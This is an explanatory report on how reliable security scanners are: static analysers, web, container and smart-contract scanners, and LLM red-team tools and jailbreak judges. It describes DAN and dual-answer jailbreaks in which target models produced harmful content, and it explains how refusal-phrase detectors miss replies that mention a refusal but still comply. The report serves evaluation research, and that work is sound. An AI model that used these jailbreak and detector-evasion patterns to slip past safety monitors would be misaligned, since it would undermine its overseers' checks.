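Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested the tools at an earlier point, when a programmer submits a change that will contribute to a vulnerability. They ran five C and C++ analysers on 815 such changes, which led to 319 vulnerabilities, and counted any warning inside a vulnerable function as a detection. Flawfinder produced warnings for 52% of the changes, the most of any single tool, and the five tools together produced warnings for 78%. Only 10% of the vulnerabilities went without any warning, because a vulnerability can build up over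 several changes, giving the tools several chances to catch it. But at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

### Lenient and strict matching

The Java study shows how much the matching rule can change a result. Semgrep found the most flaws of any tool, 60 of 165, when any warning in the right file counted. Under the strictest rule, the same output matched 9 flaws, so Semgrep tied for fourth place and its miss rate rose from 64% to 95%.

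The better rule for judging a clean result depends on how the report became clean. If the tool never raised anything about the vulnerable code, even the most lenient rule counts a miss. But teams often reach a clean report by working through a list of warnings, and someone who dismisses an irrelevant warning about that code will leave the flaw in place. The strict rules count that as a miss and the lenient ones don't, so the lenient figures probably understate how often flaws remain after people have cleaned up a report by hand.

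Li and colleagues also ran the Java tools on the repaired version of each program, where the warnings should have disappeared. SpotBugs, with a security plugin, had found 17 flaws under the strict rule, and it still reported 16 of them after the repair. Horusec still reported 6 of its 21, and CodeQL 5 of its 11. If we count only the warnings that disappeared after the repair, SpotBugs found 1 of the 165 flaws, CodeQL 6 and Horusec 15. This test is harsh, because some repairs make the suspicious pattern safe without removing it. Still, if a tool gives the same warning before and after the repair, a team can't use it to check whether the flaw is gone.

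### Planted flaws and real ones

Tools do much better on flaws that researchers have written to test them. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the analyser Infer found 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet Test Suite, a large set of small faulty programs. Similar studies report detection rates around 80%, and sometimes 100% for a single type of flaw.

Li and colleagues ran the same seven tools on planted and real flaws. The planted flaws came from the OWASP Benchmark, which contains 2,740 short Java test cases, about half of them vulnerable. Contrast had the highest score there, 84% on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of warnings that are correct. It found only one of the 165 real flaws, the worst result of the seven tools. Horusec, which did best on the real flaws, scored 30% on the planted ones.

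SpotBugs and CodeQL caught all the planted path traversal flaws but only about 17% of the real ones. In path traversal, input such as "../" makes a program open a file outside its proper folder. The real flaws can be harder to trace. In a typical planted case, the program reads a file name from a cookie and uses it a few lines later in the same method. In one of the real cases, a class stores the path, after inadequate cleaning, when the program creates an object, and a different method uses it later. To find that flaw, a tool has to follow the value through the object from one method to the other.

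Most evidence about static analysers comes from small tests that their own developers put together. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed the research papers behind 246 security analysers. Nearly all the developers had evaluated their tools on custom benchmarks, and they claimed to have found a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit with only 11.8% of the tools. The other tools may still be able to find such vulnerabilities, since a developer who tests only on a small benchmark has little chance to discover one. But a published detection rate is weak evidence about how a tool performs on real programs unless the flaws in the test were also real.

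### Why the analysers missed them

Missing rules explain few of the undetected flaws. Li and colleagues checked the 117 Java flaws that all seven tools missed and found only three for which no tool had a rule. Individual tools had more gaps, and a team wouldn't always learn of them from the developers. Insider's developers claim that it covers the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks, but it has no rule for path traversal.

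For at least 90 of the 117, a rule existed but was too crude. Horusec has three rules for path traversal but found none of the planted path traversal vulnerabilities, because the rules look for a few fixed pieces of text. CodeQL's default rule treats a file name as safe once the program has applied any check to it, even an inadequate one. For example, if the program deletes every "../" from the name, an attacker can write "..././", which becomes "../" after the deletion, and CodeQL will not report the vulnerability.

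The remaining 24 flaws are hard for any static analyser to find. Some of them let an input use up a program's memory or processing time. To catch those, the tool would have to work out how large a number can grow as it passes through every loop.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined 350 errors from the bug trackers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, all of which the tools' developers had confirmed and fixed. Many of the rules concern programming style, not security, but the errors show how a rule can fail. SpotBugs warned about an unsafe way of comparing two pieces of text, but stopped warning when the programmer added the word "final" to one of the variables, which did not fix the problem. A PMD rule correctly flagged a comparison with "8" but missed the same comparison written with "3 + 5". In about 36% of the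 errors the developers had overlooked a particular case, and in 29% the tool did not handle some feature of the language or a library.

Those percentages include both misses and false alarms, and only 80 of the 350 errors were misses. That low share probably reflects what users notice more than how the tools fail, because false alarms interrupt users' work, while users see nothing to report when a tool misses a problem. When Cui and colleagues looked for errors themselves, by rewriting programs in ways that should not affect the warnings, 12 of the 14 new errors they found were misses.

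Sometimes the analyser fails to finish. CodeQL produced no results for the Binutils programs in the C study, even after more than two weeks and several attempts. Binutils contained 59 of the 192 flaws, and Lipp and colleagues counted them all as misses. Under the most lenient rule, this gives CodeQL a miss rate of about 70%, compared with about 57% on the programs it finished. The lower rate describes CodeQL's analysis when it works, but a team that ran it on all 27 programs and looked only at the findings would miss closer to 70% of the flaws.

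### Scanners that probe a running application

Web application scanners resemble model scanners more closely, because both send hostile input to a live system and inspect the response. In a web application scanner, a crawler follows links to find pages and input fields, an attack module fills the fields with malicious values, and an analysis module checks the responses for signs that the attack worked.

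In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) built WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site with 16 planted flaws, and ran eleven scanners on it, some free and some costing tens of thousands of dollars. They wrote a new site partly because vendors might have tuned their scanners to the well-known test sites. No scanner found more than six of the flaws, and all eleven missed the same eight. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

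Every scanner found at least two flaws, so none of these scans was clean. But if the site's owner had fixed everything one of the best scanners reported and run it again, the second scan could have been clean with ten flaws still in place.

The result depended heavily on how much help the scanner had. Doupé and colleagues ran each scanner three times: with only the home page's address, with a working login, and after a person had browsed to every vulnerable page while the scanner recorded the traffic. Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*, calls the first approach "point-and-shoot". Six scanners found a flaw behind a Flash form, but only after a person had visited the page. Doupé and colleagues argue that crawling matters most because a scanner can't find a flaw on a page it never reaches, while one with weak attacks still might.

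The scanners also failed to reach several of the eight vulnerabilities that none of them found. One was in the picture upload, and no scanner managed to upload a picture. Another required the scanner to register an account with a malicious first name and then visit a page listing users with similar names. A third was in the comments on pictures, where the user has to confirm a preview before the comment appears.

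The administrator's account had the user name "admin" and the password "admin". One scanner, NTOSpider, logged in with that combination but did not report a weak password. Its analysis module failed to recognise that the attack had worked, even though the site responded differently to it than to every other login attempt. A jailbreak detector makes the same kind of error when it fails to flag a successful jailbreak.

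Another flaw let anyone view a private profile by changing the user number in the address. Eight scanners never changed the number. Of the three that did, only one tried a value that opened another profile, and it could not detect that the page should have been private.

The shop had two design flaws. A customer could apply the same coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing, and anyone who had the address of a high-quality photo could download it without paying. Every request and reply in these attacks looks normal, so a scanner can recognise the problem only if somebody has specified what the shop is supposed to charge for. The students found the coupon flaw but missed the unpaid downloads.

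The tools in this study are 16 years old, and the researchers chose the flaws, so the exact rates don't apply to current scanners. A single test site also can't show how often each kind of flaw occurs in practice. Bau's *State of the Art* compared the categories that web scanners test with real-world vulnerabilities. A scanner that misses half the categories on a test site might miss far more or far fewer than half of the flaws in real sites, depending on which categories are common.

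### Detectors that use language models

The newest comparison, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows a large improvement. It tested four traditional analysers, five specialised detectors built on language models, and two general coding agents on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. A report counted as a detection only if it identified the vulnerable point in the code. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 28% of the flaws, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, missed 38%. CodeQL missed 86%. Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer found none of the 110 flaws in C and C++.

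Stronger models than the two in these agents now exist, so today's agents probably miss fewer flaws. However, the flaws in these tests came from published benchmarks, and the models' training data may have included some of them or their fixes. That would make the agents perform better in these tests than on a new program.

The specialised detectors did worse than the general agents, and some found almost no flaws. Giving them a newer model hardly changed how many they caught. RepoAudit, a specialised detector, found 2 of the 110 flaws in C and C++, while Codex found 66 using the same model, GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute the detectors' poor results to rigid procedures that leave the model little room to explore the code.

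The researchers also tested one cause of misses. Fifty of the flaws were memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a tool that doesn't recognise them can't detect leaks that involve them. When the researchers supplied a list of these functions, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. The code and the flaws were the same in both runs, so most of CodeQL's original misses came from missing information about the project. It still missed 22 leaks for other reasons, such as its assumption that other code will release memory stored in certain places.

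The agents, by contrast, tended to overlook flaws in long files, where they searched for familiar function names instead of reading everything. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent noticed the project's own memory function, so neither found the leak. In another case, Claude Code judged some code safe because the program releases the memory further down, but the function can return before reaching that point.

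### Flaws that nobody has found

All these miss rates cover only flaws that somebody had already found. The flaws that matter most after a clean scan are those nobody has found, and the studies can't show how many exist or what share of them a tool would catch.

A miss rate measured on known flaws could be too high or too low, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser. If developers fix what their analysers report before they release a program, the easy flaws never get a CVE number, and the benchmark is left with those that such tools tend to miss. This would make the miss rate too high. It could be too low because some flaws are so obscure that no person or tool has noticed them, and an average scanner presumably does worse on these than on flaws that somebody has found.

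Build problems shrink the samples further. Charoenwet and colleagues began with 5,354 code changes in C and C++ projects but could use only 815, mainly because many of the projects were hard to compile automatically. Li and colleagues began with 680 Java programs and could package 165. Programs that are hard to build may also be hard to scan, in which case excluding them would make the tools look better than they are.

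Even a benchmark's "safe" programs can contain flaws. Frama-C's *Static analysis benchmarks* (2012) describes a definite bug in one of the repaired programs in Verisec, a benchmark that pairs vulnerable C programs with repaired versions. The original code had two bugs, but its developers had noticed and fixed only one, so the other remained in both the real software and the benchmark. The benchmark would have counted a report of the remaining bug as a false alarm and a failure to report it as a correct result.

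Programs in current use have no list of flaws to check a scanner's results against, so when Li, Jiang and colleagues ran their tools on 24 active projects and modules, they could estimate the share of false alarms but not the share of misses. Even so, some of the clean scans were contradicted by another tool. CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer reported no memory leaks in the sound and memory-management code of the Linux kernel, while Codex reported eight and judged six of them to be real. That Codex judged its own reports is a reason for caution, though it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of the 621 reports they checked across all the tools. If the six are real, the other three tools' clean results were wrong, and the number of leaks Codex missed is unknown.

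## How far software scanners agree, and whether their error rates carry over to models

When three scanners examined the same 52,895 container images, only 2.7% of the vulnerabilities they reported appeared in all three reports. A container image packages an application with the libraries and operating-system files it needs. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, selected images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, choosing those whose flaws would reach the most users. The scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner, list the packages in an image and look up each version in databases of known vulnerabilities. They produced 80.7 million distinct findings, counting a vulnerability once for each package it affects in each image, and 66.8% of these findings came from only one scanner.

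Without a list of the real vulnerabilities, the comparison can't give a miss rate. But for two-thirds of the findings, only one of the three scanners raised a warning. Unless the scanners recorded the same flaw under different names, either that warning was false or the other two missed a real vulnerability.

Different names explain part of the gap. In *A Uniform Random-Sample Security Measurement of Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski and Kreutz ignored package names and counted each CVE number once per image, across 2,879 randomly drawn images. All three scanners reported a higher share of the findings, 11.1%, but 70.5% still came from only one scanner.

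Complete agreement is even rarer with more tools. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven container scanners on 48 images and found no vulnerability that all seven reported. This is largely due to one outlier, Vexy, which had no findings in common with Grype or Snyk. But even the five tools that agreed most shared only 3.4% of their combined findings. The closest pair, Trivy and Grype, shared 69%.

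Docker Hub listed no vulnerabilities for eight of the 48 images. The scanners' totals for those eight ranged from 1 to about 1,300, and Docker's own scanner, Scout, reported 14. DepScan and Snyk marked none of their findings as active and unpatched, while Scout marked 2, Trivy 42 and Grype 112. The same eight images can therefore pass or fail depending on the tool and on which findings count.

Tools that analyse code instead of looking up versions also disagree. In *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Durieux and Abreu (2019) ran nine analysers on 47,518 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. At least one tool flagged 93% of the contracts. One tool, Oyente, flagged 73%, while another, Maian, flagged 0.4%. At least one tool reported an arithmetic flaw in 37,597 contracts, but four or more tools agreed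 in only 937 of them.

Agreement doesn't prove that a finding is real, either. HoneyBadger, one of the nine tools, looks for contracts that only appear vulnerable, which their owners set up as traps for thieves. In 15 contracts where it found a fake flaw of one kind, three of the others reported a flaw of that kind.

### Failed scans that look clean

Trivy failed on about a fifth of the 52,895 images, while the other scanners in the study failed on between 1% and 5%. Four in five of Trivy's error messages were for timeouts while waiting for its cache, which another process might be using. The failures therefore came mostly from the number of copies running at once rather than from the images. In the random sample, Trivy failed on about a third of the images.

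A script that counts findings returns zero for both a failed scan and a clean one. Only 3.7% of the images had no vulnerability reported by any scanner. If a team had run Trivy alone and counted each missing report as zero findings, most of its apparently clean results could easily have been failed scans.

The failed scans also slightly reduced the agreement between the tools, because all three can't report the same finding in an image that one of them didn't scan. If the failed images had an average number of findings, leaving them out would raise the share of findings reported by all three tools from 2.7% to about 3.4%.

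Some scans finish without an error but report nothing because the tool couldn't interpret its input. Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues (2025), in *SBOMproof*, found this with software bills of materials (SBOMs), machine-readable lists of the packages in a product. US and EU rules now require companies to supply SBOMs, and a customer may scan the list with a different tool from the one that wrote it. Many combinations of tools found no vulnerabilities. Trivy, for example, finds nothing unless the list includes an extra entry naming the operating system. When Bufalino and colleagues converted the lists into the format each scanner expected, the scanners found many of the missing vulnerabilities.

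Time limits can cause similar problems. Durieux and Abreu stopped each analysis after 30 minutes and kept the partial results. Only one tool, Manticore, reached the limit, so it may not have finished analyzing a contract it didn't flag.

### Why the scanners disagree

The databases seem to matter most. Across pairs of the seven tools Churakova and colleagues compared, the number of shared databases had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of shared findings. A database also limits what a scanner can find in a particular system. Fedora and Arch Linux had few or no serious findings in Kapelinski and Kreutz's *A Multi-Scanner Census of the Linux Operating-System Base Images of Docker Hub*, which covers 5,606 images. The number of findings depended partly on how fully each distribution publishes its vulnerabilities and partly on how quickly it fixes them, so a low count could reflect incomplete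 publication or fast fixes.

Scanners can also appear to disagree when they report the same flaw under different identifiers. For example, one flaw in the Jinja template library has a CVE number, a different number in GitHub's database and a third in Snyk's. This explains only a little of the disagreement. When Churakova and colleagues compared only findings with CVE numbers, the overlap between Trivy and Grype rose from 69% to 76%, and the overlap between most other pairs barely changed.

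The tools also match packages differently. On Debian Linux, the passwd package is built from source code called shadow, which also produces several other packages. Some scanners report a flaw once, under the source name, while Trivy and Grype report it for every package built from that source. Bufalino and colleagues found that, over the full set of Debian packages, these two repeated each set of CVEs for about seven packages on average. A flaw that another scanner counts once can therefore appear seven times in their results.

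Some tools look for different things. In the census of base images, OSV-Scanner reported about 16,000 flaws, all in programming-language packages, while Grype reported 636,000 flaws overall. In *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2021), Kaur, Dugré and colleagues compared three scanners and traced most of one large disagreement to a single decision about scope. Of the 4,453 vulnerabilities that only the Anchore scanner reported, 4,443 were in one package, linux-libc-dev, which contains header files from the Linux kernel. The other two scanners ignored most or all of that package's vulnerabilities.

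It is reasonable for a scanner to leave out kernel flaws, because a container runs on its host's kernel and isn't affected by a kernel flaw listed in its image. When Bufalino and colleagues removed kernel packages from 20 popular Debian images, Trivy's count fell from 4,547 to 1,243, while Docker Scout's stayed at 221. Many of the findings the two scanners disagreed on therefore have no bearing on whether the container is safe.

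Other disagreements came from errors. Anchore skipped vulnerabilities in packages whose version number contained a colon. For Ubuntu 14.04, the vulnerability database had one entry for standard support and one for extended support. Clair read the extended-support entry and the other two scanners read the standard one, and both approaches missed some vulnerabilities.

A single tool's results can also vary with its input. Churakova and colleagues had Trivy scan the images directly and then scan SBOMs that Trivy had made from them. The two sets of results overlapped by only 55%, less than Trivy's results overlapped with Grype's.

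### Why 66.9% is not the best scanner's sensitivity

The best of the three scanners in the large Docker Hub study reported 66.9% of the pooled findings. Kapelinski and colleagues conclude from this that a team using one tool misses about one vulnerability in three. That would follow only if every pooled finding were real and the pool included every vulnerability.

Suppose the pool contains 100 findings and the best scanner reported 67 of them. If the other 33 are false, it missed no real flaw that the other tools found. If all 100 are real, but the images contain another 100 flaws that no tool reported, it found 67 out of 200, or about a third. In both cases, it reported 67% of the pool.

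The study didn't check by hand which vulnerabilities were real. It did check a sample of 1,100 detections from its scan for passwords and keys, and 1,097 of them were not credentials. Version lookups are probably much more accurate, but the example shows why the tool with the most findings shouldn't set the standard. A scanner that reports many false findings raises its own share of the pool and lowers every other tool's share.

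A scanner's share of the pooled findings also depends on which other tools are in the comparison, and a scanner run alone always has a share of 100%. Grype, which had the 66.9% share, reported about 89% of the pooled findings in the census of base images. That census covered different images and counted findings without package names, and the other tools in it had narrower scopes.

Official lists of vulnerabilities can be incomplete, so a finding that isn't on one may still be real. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) scores tools against such a list, but calls the share of a tool's findings that appear on it "overlap".

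### Estimating what every tool missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws are missing from the pool. Biologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects a group of inspectors missed, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) note in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

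Suppose tool A finds 60 flaws, tool B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A has found 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A finds 60% of all flaws too, its 60 findings imply a total of 100:

estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different flaws, so about 20 remain undetected. A found 75% of those 80, but its estimated sensitivity is 60%.

The calculation assumes that A is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not B found it. It also assumes that both lists are correct and use the same name for the same flaw. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. A still reports 60 flaws and B still reports 50, and the true totals are invented for illustration.

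| Situation | On both lists | Estimated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tools, correct lists | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Tools share rules | 40 | 75 | 100 |
| Tools have different scopes | 5 | 600 | 120 |
| Ten shared flaws have different names | 20 | 150 | 100 |
| Ten of A's findings are false | 30 | 100 | 83 |

Tools with the same rules tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the second row, the two lists together contain 70 different flaws, so the estimate implies that only 5 are unseen when there are 30. Four of the nine smart-contract tools are Oyente or build on it, so those four may miss the same flaws.

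Shared databases have the same effect. For the Alpine Linux versions of 20 popular images, Alpine's records listed 78 vulnerabilities, but five of the six toolsets that Bufalino and colleagues tested found between 7 and 11. Many of the tools relied on a database that lists a package only after someone has confirmed that a flaw affects it. If two of these tools each found the same 11 vulnerabilities, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 11, with none missed.

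Different scopes cause the opposite error. If A mostly checks operating-system packages and B mostly checks programming-language libraries, few flaws can appear on both lists, and the small overlap makes the estimate of unseen flaws far too high. For two tools with no findings in common, such as Vexy and Snyk, the formula divides by zero.

False findings also make the estimate too high, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. McBurney, Kwong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, used the method to estimate cases of whooping cough. Doctors' billing records contained many false cases, and correcting for them lowered the estimate for people aged one and over from 132,528 to 20,490.

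These errors can be large in practice. In the census of base images, the counts and overlap for Trivy and Grype give an estimated total of about 810,000 vulnerabilities, while those for Trivy and Clair give about 380,000. Grype alone reported 636,000. The counts don't show whether the lower estimate is right. If it is, at least a quarter of a million of Grype's findings are false. If it isn't, the most likely reason is that Trivy and Clair miss many of the same vulnerabilities.

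More tools would help a little. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two sources are independent requires a third. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors for software inspections. But however many sources are used, the estimate leaves out any flaw that all of them are bound to miss.

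### What applies to model scanners

Several of these causes have close counterparts in model scanners. A model scanner that replays stored prompts can't find a weakness that none of them triggers, just as a container scanner can't report a vulnerability that isn't in its database. Narrow rules also cause misses in both kinds of scanner. Anchore missed a flaw because of a colon in a version number, and garak's DAN detector misses a jailbroken reply that lacks the expected marker.

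Categories are just as hard to compare. Durieux and Abreu had to sort 141 types of warning into ten categories by hand, and 44 of the types didn't fit any of them. Model scanners have no common set of categories either. Two scanners can both report zero findings for "prompt injection" after sending entirely different attacks, and detectors can also classify identical replies differently.

Model scanners also share parts. Both garak and Giskard include the GOAT attack, and different tools can use the same public datasets or the same judge model. If two scans use the same judge, it will probably misclassify the same kinds of reply in both.

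The comparison with software scanners is limited because a model's failures can be intermittent. Two lookups of the same image in the same database should give the same answer, but a model can refuse a prompt four times and comply on the fifth. Suppose a prompt that exploits a weakness succeeds 20% of the time, and two scanners with perfect detectors each send it five times. Each scanner has a 67% chance of finding the weakness. Both find it 45% of the time, only one does 44% of the time, and neither does 11% of the time. So about half of the detected weaknesses of this kind would be found by only one scanner, even though the two scanners are identical. In the container studies, that much disagreement would point to differences between the tools or their inputs.

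Random failures also distort capture-recapture estimates. If a model had 200 weaknesses, half of which worked on 20% of replies and half on 1%, two scanners that each collected five replies to each prompt would each find about 72 weaknesses. They would share about 45 of these, which gives an estimate of 115 in total. The estimate would leave out nearly all the weaknesses that rarely work, because the ones both scanners find are mostly those that are easy to trigger.

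Models also have no register that defines what counts as one failure, as CVE numbers do for known software flaws. If one scanner succeeds with 60 prompts and another with 50, all worded differently, they have no prompts in common and the formula divides by zero. If we group the same prompts into eight broad categories and both scanners have a hit in each, the estimated total is eight, which means neither scanner missed any. Neither result is more correct, because nobody has agreed whether a reworded jailbreak is a new flaw.

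The lessons that carry over from software scanners are about how to interpret a scan with no findings. A team should first confirm that the scan ran and could interpret what it received, and then find out what the tool means by each category. Churakova and colleagues recommend that teams adding a second scanner combine tools whose results overlap little. For model scanners, that means using different attack methods and a different judge, which a team can check in the settings before running either scan. Low overlap isn't enough by itself, because a tool that reports mostly false findings also overlaps little with the others.

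None of the percentages carry over to model scanners. The 66.9% isn't a sensitivity even for Grype, and the agreement figures depend on package names, database entries and CVE numbers, which have no equivalent in a model's replies. The miss rates in the previous section do measure how often scanners missed known flaws, but only for particular tools and collections of flaws. They don't show whether a model scanner would miss more or less. The software evidence does justify caution about assuming that a scan would report a weakness if there were one. To measure how likely that is, a team needs to run a positive control with its own scanner and settings.

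## Model-scanner detectors checked against labelled replies

Since 2024, researchers have checked model scanners' detectors against human-labelled replies and found many errors. Only failures to detect a successful attack can make a scan falsely clean, but most published error rates combine these misses with false alarms.

Brokman and colleagues were the first to check scanner detectors against labelled replies. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on dangerous code, against four models (Llama 3, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. They kept only replies with a clear outcome, which probably made the detectors look better than they are in ordinary use.

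Brokman and colleagues' 37% error rate is a worst case, from garak's attacks that exploit a model's biases or get it to continue a harmful text. For these attacks, the margin of error in garak's attack success rate was 26% with Command-R as the target and 13% with GPT-4o. Brokman and colleagues equate the 26% margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They also describe the 37% more loosely as the share of attacks misclassified, so it may include some false alarms.

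One misclassified reply came from a jailbreak that told the target to play DAN, a character without moral limits. The target accepted the role and wrote that it was willing to produce unethical content. Giskard's detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed the reply.

In another case, the attacker asked for two answers to each question, one ordinary and one in the style of DAN. The target refused in the first answer but gave the requested advice on hiding one's tracks online in the second. The judge marked the attack as failed because part of the reply was a refusal, even though its explanation described the second answer as providing information. Anyone who read the explanations for the passes could have caught this mistake.

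Brokman and colleagues describe five misclassified replies. Four come from successful attacks that the detectors missed. The fifth is a false alarm, in which a judge faulted a proper refusal because it didn't offer users a way to report problems. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different causes, so the ratio of four to one doesn't show how common each type of error is.

### Same replies, different detector

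Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), from the same research group at Fujitsu, later studied garak alone, with far more replies, in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran version 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, using up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories. The scans, each repeated three times, produced about 23,000 replies.

Each reply was judged twice, once by garak's default detectors, most of which follow fixed rules, and once by Grok-4.1, which had general instructions for deciding whether an attack had worked. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% for the category Continuation to 97% for Misleading.

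To find out which verdicts were wrong, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It received the attack's goal, the prompt and the reply, and gave its own verdict without seeing the detector's or the judge's. Measured against the verifier, the default detectors were 72% accurate on average across the 22 categories, and the judge was 89% accurate. The table shows some of the variation between categories.

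| Attack category | What the attack tries to get | Default detector | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for a false claim | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 21% | 95% |
| Divergence | Endless repetition that breaks down into other text | 37% | 100% |
| Topic | Engagement with a controversial subject | 51% | 60% |
| DAN | A model that ignores its rules | 66% | 92% |
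| Grandma | Product keys and similar secrets | 76% | 96% |
| TAP | A forbidden answer, through repeated revision of the prompt | 82% | 75% |
| Leak Replay | Text from the training data | 88% | 79% |
| ANSI Escape | Control codes for a computer terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Strings that security software recognises | 100% | 98% |

The averages weight every category equally, so very bad results on Misleading and MalwareGen noticeably lower the default detectors' average. Without those two categories, the default detectors would average 78.5%, and the judge would still average 89%.

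The default detectors did better than the judge in the last four categories. In three of those, the attack is meant to elicit a particular string or code, which a simple text search is well suited to finding. The exception is TAP, where another judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 94%. The difference for ANSI Escape is too small to be meaningful.

These scores depend on the accuracy of the verifier, whose verdicts matched the labels given by one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies. It raised ten false alarms and missed four successes. If the verifier is wrong on 7% of replies overall, the true accuracy is between 65% and 79% for the default detectors and between 82% and 96% for the judge. The judge would still be more accurate overall, though perhaps not in every category.

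The verifier and the judge may also make the same mistakes, since both are language models working from similar instructions. In the Package Hallucination category, an attack succeeds if the target recommends a software package that doesn't exist. A criminal can then publish a malicious package under that name. Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge* describes how judges fall short on this task, because the reply doesn't contain the information needed to check it. The verifier had no list of real packages either, so the judge's 96% score in this category may partly reflect shared errors.

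### Why 28% error isn't a 28% miss rate

If the default detectors are 72% accurate, they misjudge 28% of replies, but they don't necessarily miss 28% of successful attacks. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 replies, of which 100 are successful attacks, and the detectors misjudge 280. They could have caught all 100 successes and raised 280 false alarms, or missed all 100 and raised 180 false alarms. Accuracy is 72% in both cases, but sensitivity is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

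Accuracy is even less informative when attacks rarely work. If 20 attacks in 1,000 succeed, a detector that never marks a reply as a hit is 98% accurate, and every scan that uses it reports a clean result.

Erez and colleagues don't separate the default detectors' misses from their false alarms. The 2% score for Misleading could mean that the targets supported false claims almost every time and the detector passed nearly all of those replies, which would make a clean result worthless. It could equally mean that the targets behaved well and the detector flagged nearly every reply, so a clean result would almost never occur.

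A detector's design suggests which errors to expect. garak's MitigationBypass detector searches for phrases that ChatGPT used when it refused requests, and marks a hit if it finds none. It raises a false alarm when a target refuses in other words, and misses a successful attack when a reply contains one of the phrases but still answers the harmful question. The detector for DAN jailbreaks searches for a sign that the attack succeeded and passes everything else, so its errors are more likely to be misses.

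garak also includes a small language model, ModernBERTRefusal, which its developers trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples to tell refusals from other replies. It should cope better with new wording than a list of phrases does. However, it still measures whether the target refused, and a reply can refuse one part of a request and answer the rest.

### When one detector finds nothing and another finds many hits

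Chouldechova and colleagues cite a result that was clean under only one detector. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested many jailbreaks on many models. For one jailbreak, PAP-top5, string matching gave a success rate of 0% on every model, while another detector, the BabyBLUE judge, gave rates of up to 43%, even for GPT models.

BabyBLUE can make mistakes too, so 43% may not be the true rate. But Mei and colleagues were mainly concerned with false alarms, such as flagging replies that sound harmful but contain invented information, and they built the judge with that problem in mind. It would be surprising if all its hits were false. If even a fraction were real, a team that relied on string matching would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those models.

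Chouldechova and colleagues also found a case where changing the detector reversed which of two models looked more vulnerable to a jailbreak. A rule-based detector put the jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. With a pass threshold between 36% and 40%, Haiku would pass only under the rule-based detector and Sonnet only under the ChatGPT judge.

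Judges also often disagree with each other. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess 563,216 replies from 16 models. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only about 0.1 for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and ask the target to combine the answers.

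Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% of a separate set of 42,899 replies, while a judge based on Claude flagged 25.1%. With a 5% threshold, only the Llama Guard 4 result would count as clean. Jeon and colleagues also report miss rates, but these are weak evidence because the labels describe the prompts rather than the replies. A refused request and an answered one can carry the same label, so the labels don't show whether an attack worked.

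### How often judges miss successes

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six detectors on two sets of human-labelled replies and gives enough detail to work out their miss rates. One set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies, none of which is an outright refusal. People labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks.

Mu reports the accuracy of each detector and its F1 score. F1 combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real:

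F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each detector's accuracy and F1 score, together with the known number of real successes, determine how many of those successes it missed. The table gives these counts for three judges. All three used the same underlying model, so the differences come from how they used it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes missed, out of 73 | False alarms, out of 257 |
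|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 6 (8%) | 10 |
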